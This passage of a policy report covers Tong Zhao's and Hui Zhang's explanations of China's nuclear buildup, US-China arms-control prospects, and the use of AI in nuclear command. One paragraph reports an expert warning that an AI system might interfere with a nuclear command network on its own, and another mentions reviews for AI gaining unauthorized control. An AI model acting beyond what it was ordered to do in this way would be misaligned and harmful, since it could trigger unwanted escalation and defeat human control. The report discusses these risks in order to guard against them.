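In his 2021 essay, Zhao attributed China's nuclear buildup mainly to fear of American hostility. The 2024 report keeps that fear but adds Xi's ambition and Beijing's decision-making, so American policy explains less of the buildup. The report also no longer treats acknowledging mutual vulnerability as the central remedy. Zhao wanted Washington to consider how its countermeasures could feed Chinese insecurity, separate likely threats from remote ones, and make its nuclear policy less ambiguous. He wanted Beijing to say what worries it, work out what would reassure it, review its nuclear policy more rigorously, and reassure its neighbors about its conventional forces.

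He also recommended that the two governments discuss principles of behavior from the top down and sponsor joint studies by experts. As a doctoral student, he had seen better long-term prospects in contact from below. As late as 2018, Acton, Zhao and Li had urged governments in *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear Entanglement* not to wait for better political relations before managing new technologies. By 2024, he thought it was becoming harder to keep nuclear questions separate from the political rivalry.

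Zhao's advice that Beijing examine its leader's beliefs is hard to follow in the system he described, where experts have little access and those beliefs go largely unchallenged. He did not expect easy solutions, but he argued that the size of the danger justified the effort.

### Hui Zhang's rival explanation

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, July 2026) estimated that China had about 600 nuclear warheads and was producing more. It also cited a Pentagon estimate that the longer-range JL-3 missile had replaced all the JL-2s on China's submarines. In his 2018 report on submarines, Zhao had not expected the JL-3 soon.

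Hui Zhang, a nuclear physicist at Harvard's Belfer Center who wrote one of the books Zhao reviewed, puts the total at 620. Estimates of the arsenal's growth depend on the starting figure. Zhao cites American government assessments of about 200 warheads in 2019, which would mean the arsenal has roughly tripled, but Zhang's figure for that year is 290.

Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, drew on Chinese-language sources to argue that the country's leaders have always sized their nuclear force against whichever state they considered the main adversary. In 1965, when China faced both superpowers, it planned four missiles. The shortest-range missile could reach American bases in South Korea and Taiwan, and the longest-range one was meant for the continental United States. After border clashes in 1969, the Soviet Union became the main threat. Once leaders judged in the 1980s that they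 could strike back at Soviet cities, they stopped building and producing warhead material. China then had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, but Washington was nearly an ally.

Zhang argues that after 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary, and that it set the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015–16. China still wanted to be able to strike back reliably, but now against a country with far better means of destroying missiles on the ground and in flight.

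Zhang's account has a good answer to Zhao's point about the sudden pace. In 1983 China was mainly worried about the Soviet Union, so an American missile shield was a lesser problem. In 2002 its leaders did not yet consider the United States the main adversary, and by the time they did, they had a lot of catching up to do.

The two explanations overlap, because identifying the main adversary requires a political judgment. In December 2012, nineteen days after taking power, Xi told the generals in charge of China's missiles that their force was a "pillar of our status as a great power." He also told them to plan for military intervention by "a powerful enemy," according to an internal summary that The New York Times verified, in a report carried by The Japan Times (2024). His remarks support both Zhao's emphasis on status and Zhang's on intervention. Zhao and Zhang disagree mainly about what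 determined the size of the new force.

Planning documents from 2015–16 would help most. If they contain a target close to what China is now building, along with estimates of how many missiles would survive an American attack, Zhang is probably right. In *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Zhao wrote that the clearest decision to accelerate came in early 2021, after the first Trump administration had attacked China's political system during the pandemic. Zhang and Zhao could both be partly right if Xi approved one target in 2016 and raised it in 2021.

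China has also reportedly added lower-yield weapons for use against American bases in East Asia. It does not need these to strike back at American cities, which requires long-range missiles that can survive an attack. Zhao sees the lower-yield weapons as part of the Chinese military's long-standing wish to have the same options as the United States.

Another test is when China stops expanding its arsenal. Zhang's example from the 1980s implies that it will stop when its leaders feel able to retaliate, and he concludes that the arsenal's final size will depend heavily on American missile defenses and on American weapons that can destroy Chinese missiles. But Tiedens (2026) found in *Risks of Racing*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that Chinese threat perception is "relatively inelastic" because of domestic factors and old distrust. If so, American restraint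 might not much change how far China builds up.

Zhao's explanation is harder to test because it predicts more warheads whether relations get worse or better. If political hostility drives the buildup, better relations should slow it. Yet he argued in Foreign Affairs that Beijing takes Washington's recent friendliness as proof that the buildup works, and so sees little reason to change course.

Zhao explains better than Zhang why China is acquiring weapons it does not need for simple retaliation and why some Chinese officials seem confused about the policy, though Zhang better explains when the buildup began.

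### First use, seen from both capitals

In September, Zhao's *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026) turned from the causes of the buildup to how China and the United States misread each other. Its six issue areas cover the purposes of nuclear deterrence, no first use, escalation control, the application of high-level principles, the meaning of strategic stability, missile defense, outer space, and the spread of nuclear weapons in the region.

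Zhao described parts of the relationship as a security dilemma, as he had in his work on missile defense. In his view, researchers often stop there without asking why the two sides interpret the same behavior so differently. He attributed these differences to both sides' questionable assumptions and ambiguous doctrines.

His discussion of damage limitation (destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch or intercepting them in flight) illustrates such a gap. Washington considers this a rational aim that its superior forces make possible, and denies planning to fight and win a nuclear war.

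Chinese analysts judge a nuclear strategy by whether the state would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it seeks to win a nuclear war. American policy documents keep a role for nuclear weapons against some non-nuclear threats, and American scholars have debated whether the United States could disarm a rival completely. Damage limitation looks to these analysts like part of a plan to win. They consider China's own strategy defensive because it aims only to deter nuclear attack.

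American strategists doubt that China would keep to this in a war. They expect it to threaten escalation if it were losing, as any other nuclear power would. Zhao wrote in Foreign Affairs that Chinese strategists have a similar fear. They think China's conventional forces are beginning to outpace America's in East Asia, so they see no need to use nuclear weapons first, but they worry that a weakening United States might. American officials are less sure that China could take Taiwan by conventional means, so each government thinks the other could lose a conventional war and consider using nuclear weapons.

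China worsens the American fear by revealing so little. Its DF-26 missiles can carry conventional or nuclear warheads, and Beijing has not said how many have a nuclear role. American experts often assume that most do.

Swaine (2026) recalled a similar misunderstanding in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*. In a closed-door crisis simulation that he helped organize, the American team thought it was showing restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One exercise is limited evidence, but it shows that the two sides can misread each other this way even when they are not divided over written doctrine.

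Zhao's claim that neither country relies on nuclear first use is more debatable. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, has said the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" to manage escalation, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The Chinese military documents that Zhao himself described include nuclear threats as a possible response to conventional attacks. Each government may exaggerate the other's intentions, but better information would not remove all the fear, because some of it is justified.

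### Limited steps and criticism of Beijing

Zhao saw "little foreseeable prospect" of immediate arms control agreements. The year's events support him. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House attributes the lack of a successor partly to the war in Ukraine and partly to American concern about China's buildup. The conference that reviews the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty also ended without an agreed document.

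Others were more hopeful before a meeting of Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin planned for 19 November in Shenzhen. Zhang (2026), in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, thought the meeting could be a critical moment to start work on a three-way agreement. Williams (2026), in *Trilateral "Denuclearization"*, wanted Washington to use the talks to prepare for arms control and promote transparency. Zhao was pessimistic for domestic as well as diplomatic reasons. He wrote in Foreign Affairs that after Xi's purges of the Rocket Force, which operates most of China's nuclear missiles, generals are afraid to support anything as politically risky as arms control.

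He therefore proposed that Trump and Xi begin by discussing what would make a no-first-use commitment believable. If that went well, the United States could limit future deployments of short-range nuclear weapons in Asia in exchange for limits on comparable Chinese systems. Beijing may not like this exchange, because it would have to limit missiles it already has while the United States limited only future deployments. A limit on nuclear-armed DF-26s would also be difficult to verify, since the missile can also carry a conventional warhead.

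Zhao has also criticized Beijing directly. After China paraded its nuclear missiles through the capital in September 2025, he argued in The Economist that the country should resist fueling an arms race and would serve its own interests better by leading the effort to write nuclear rules.

He developed the criticism in Foreign Affairs in May 2026. Chinese leaders believe a stronger arsenal will make Washington treat them as equals and so stabilize the relationship. In Zhao's view, their refusal to negotiate limits or explain their forces destabilizes it by discouraging Americans who favor cooperation and strengthening the case for more American warheads and interceptors. China's military cooperation with Russia has also alarmed Europe, where Britain and France are rebuilding their arsenals.

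Beijing can counter this argument by pointing to results. Zhao acknowledged that since Trump returned to office, Washington has become more careful about Taiwan and more interested in a stable relationship built on business deals. The warheads may not be responsible, since China's conventional forces and Trump's commercial aims could also explain this caution. But Chinese leaders can already see the benefits, while many of the dangers Zhao warns about, such as a larger American arsenal and a working missile shield, would take years to appear.

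## His work on artificial intelligence and nuclear command

AI is a small part of Zhao's published work. The research topics in his Carnegie Endowment for International Peace biography range from deterrence to hypersonic weapons but do not include AI, nor is AI one of the six issue areas in his September 2026 report. He seems to have come to the subject through nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems that leaders rely on to receive warning, decide on nuclear use and send orders. China and the United States are both bringing AI into those systems.

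### Spying that looks like preparation for an attack

In April 2021, while Zhao was still in Beijing, Carnegie and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies published *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu et al., 2021), the result of four years of joint work on hacking and nuclear command. The paper names Zhao as one of fourteen Chinese experts consulted. He was not one of its seven authors, and the text does not show which parts he influenced.

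The argument starts from a government's desire to know whether a rival is preparing a nuclear strike. The rival's command network is the best place to find out, but hackers who get in to copy data have often gained the access they would need to disrupt the network later. Defenders who discover them cannot tell why they are there. If the defenders' leaders conclude that they may soon be unable to receive warnings or send orders, they will feel pressure to strike while they still can.

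In a hypothetical crisis over Taiwan, American hackers enter a Chinese military communications network to follow troop movements, but the network also carries messages for missile units. Chinese technicians find the intrusion. Beijing fears that Washington is about to cut off its missiles and moves the launchers out of their bases. American satellites detect the movement, and Washington takes it as preparation for a launch. The intrusion has led to a nuclear crisis that neither government wanted.

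Levite and colleagues were most worried about four situations:

- spying on the core of a nuclear command system;
- spying on systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, as in the example;
- a cyberattack on such shared systems that is not meant to affect nuclear forces;
- a period in which one side deeply distrusts the other and also doubts that its own command system is secure.

Secrecy makes all of these problems worse. Nuclear command and cyber operations belong to separate, closed communities, so the official who approves an intrusion may not realize how alarming it would look to the other side. A third party could also cause the confusion. Hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics planted false clues pointing to North Korea, and investigators eventually traced the attack to Russia.

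AI appears in the report mainly as a complication. Command systems already combine old and new parts that few people fully understand. Levite and colleagues warned that adding AI to early warning and command could make these systems harder for both their operators and adversaries to understand.

They recommended that each government review its cyber operations at several levels, including the political, technical and legal, before approving them. They also explored mutual promises by the two countries to stay out of each other's core nuclear command systems, spare the satellites that support them, require senior leaders to approve any operation against them, and control hackers who work from their territory or under their direction.

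The two teams disagreed about these promises. Chinese participants generally welcomed a pledge not to enter core systems, while the Americans mostly thought it unwise or impractical. The Americans favored controls on third parties, but the Chinese doubted these were feasible in the political climate of the time.

The American doubts are understandable. To keep such a pledge, both sides would need some idea of which systems count as core, but a list would also show hackers what to target. One alternative was for each country to complain when it detected an intrusion and expect the other to withdraw. This would avoid the need for a list, but a complaint would reveal what the defender can detect.

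Because the details of real command systems are secret, the authors worked from public sources and plausible scenarios. They showed how a government could mistake spying for an attack, but not how likely this is. Their advice on internal review is the most practical part, since either government could follow it without trusting or informing the other.

### His 2023 comments on AI diplomacy

Zhao's clearest public statements on AI are a few sentences he emailed to a reporter in November 2023, shortly before Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California. The South China Morning Post had reported that the two leaders were ready to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Zhao doubted it, writing that the two sides "may not be there yet" on a formal agreement. His comments appeared in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China*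 (2023). He was right, as Biden announced only that experts from the two countries would discuss the risks.

Washington was then seeking support for a nonbinding declaration on the "responsible" military use of AI. Forty-five other countries had endorsed it, but China had not. Zhao said Beijing was still focused on countering American efforts to set the standards. He added that it often refused to endorse "responsible" practices in new military technology because it considered responsibility a politically charged idea with no objective meaning.

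He also thought China was hesitant to give the United Nations General Assembly a larger role in regulating military AI. China had just abstained on a resolution that asked the UN secretary-general to collect views on autonomous weapons and passed by 164 votes to 5. According to Breaking Defense, Beijing preferred a group of government experts in Geneva that works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. The United States had historically favored Geneva too, although it voted for the resolution.

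Zhao's point about the word "responsible" needs a qualification. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) notes that China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative emphasized responsible behavior in developing military AI. Beijing can evidently accept the word when it writes the text. This fits Zhao's other remark, that China was competing with Washington over who sets the standards, better than it fits an objection to the word's vagueness.

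### What the two governments agreed on

The experts Biden had promised met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, in the first talks between the US and Chinese governments on the risks of AI. Harjani (2024) wrote in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* that the meeting was not meant to produce substantive results. In September, about 60 countries at a conference in Seoul pledged to keep humans in control of all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign, GZERO Media reported in *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024).

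Two months later, at a meeting in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, later described this as the leaders' first substantive joint statement on AI and national security (Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). The White House also said that the leaders wanted to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner," according to the news report *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide*. Zhao had said that Beijing resists the word "responsible," but its use in an American summary of the meeting is weak evidence that China had changed its mind.

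The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University called the consensus on nuclear weapons a clear red line, but its wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warnings and advice that leaders receive before they decide. An early American draft of the declaration on responsible use went further, with a call for human control over actions that inform the decision as well as those that carry it out. The United States removed that passage in 2023 because some countries would not endorse it.

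This gap matters because AI is much more likely to help with warning and analysis than to launch missiles by itself. A president or party leader could keep full authority over the launch and still rely on software to determine whether an attack is under way. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) warned that leaders under stress may trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment and may see only the options an algorithm has listed. The risk is greatest for a country that plans to launch on warning, since its leaders would have only minutes to question what they are told.

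Some Chinese experts expect the opposite effect. Saalman cited the argument in a 2018 CISS report that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when countries distrust each other, and a Chinese academic's view in a 2022 article that AI could make early warning more reliable. Both could be right if the system works as designed. But a government can hardly test its warning software against a real nuclear attack, so it may not discover some errors until a crisis.

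It is also unclear how firmly Beijing holds to the 2024 wording. In a 2025 white paper on arms control, it returned to an older, vaguer phrase, human control over "relevant weapon systems," without naming nuclear weapons. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) found that both governments remain opaque about the role of AI in nuclear command, so outsiders cannot check what either means by human control.

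### From a stalled dialogue to an alert channel

After Donald Trump returned to office, the talks lapsed for a time. China raised AI as a possible area of cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but no further discussions had followed by May 2026, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2026). That month, in APLN's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, the Chinese scholar Jiang (2026) recommended that the two leaders reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons.

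In September 2026 an unofficial group of American and Chinese security experts described a new version of the danger in the 2021 report. They warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network and leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)). In the older scenarios, a government had ordered the intrusion and knew its purpose. If an AI system did something nobody had ordered, the government that owned it might be unable to explain what had happened.

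Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) pointed out that neither measure includes verification or enforcement. She compared them to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and help them avoid accidental escalation.

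Such a channel directly addresses misread intrusions, because a government can ask about one before it reacts. But a government preparing a real attack would also deny it. The channel will probably be most useful for incidents that neither side wanted, especially if both have already used it for smaller ones.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 20 November, after returning, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more than the 2024 statement, but "involved" is weaker than "control",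 because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation without time to examine it is still involved in the decision.

Three years after Zhao doubted that a formal agreement was close, the two governments have a shared principle, a dialogue and an alert channel, but still no binding limits on military AI.

### The Nobel assembly and the Rome Declaration

In July 2026, Zhao took part in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, held in Castel Gandolfo and Rome. According to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026), the more than 200 attendees included Nobel Prize winners, religious leaders, nuclear specialists, and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

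On 14 July he sat on a panel that Kimball lists as "The Use of AI in Nuclear Weapon Systems." John Mecklin of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moderated. The other panelists were:

- Jason Pruet of OpenAI;
- Tatsujiro Suzuki of Nagasaki University;
- Andre Geim, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics;
- Oleksandra Matviichuk, whose organization shared the 2022 Nobel Peace Prize;
- Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association;
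- Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology.

The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, of which Zhao is a member, gives the session a different title, "Technology in the Service of Humanity" (APLN (2026)). Neither the network nor Kimball nor Clarke reported what Zhao said.

The assembly ended on 16 July with the Rome Declaration, published as *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026). The declaration says an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that humans keep meaningful control. It also asks nuclear states to prevent cyber operations against nuclear command, give leaders more time to decide, and move away from launch on warning.

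Zhao does not appear to have signed the declaration individually. The participants adopted it as a group, and the published text has no list of names. His attendance is therefore poor evidence that he supports every demand. Some demands, including the complete elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed period, go well beyond the limited steps he has proposed.

A treaty on AI in nuclear command would be unusually hard to negotiate. The declaration does not define "reckless," and governments that already use AI to sort warning data would surely say that their own use is careful. Inspectors can count missile silos, but to verify a treaty on AI they would need access to some of a state's most secret software, which its programmers could change after the inspectors left. The demand to keep hackers out of nuclear command also resembles the pledge that most of the American experts rejected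 in the 2021 report.

Kimball suggested smaller measures, such as independent audits, regular reports by military officials on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and automatic barriers that stop AI systems from taking steps toward nuclear escalation. The reports would be the easiest to start with, though a rival would have to take them largely on trust.

The "fail-safe reviews" that the declaration calls for would require less of governments. In a review, a state examines its own nuclear forces for ways a person or an AI system could manipulate them or gain unauthorized control. It can do this alone and keep the results secret. NTI (2026) reported that in November, former senior American officials and experts from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization, met Chinese counterparts in Beijing to discuss how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorized nuclear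 use.
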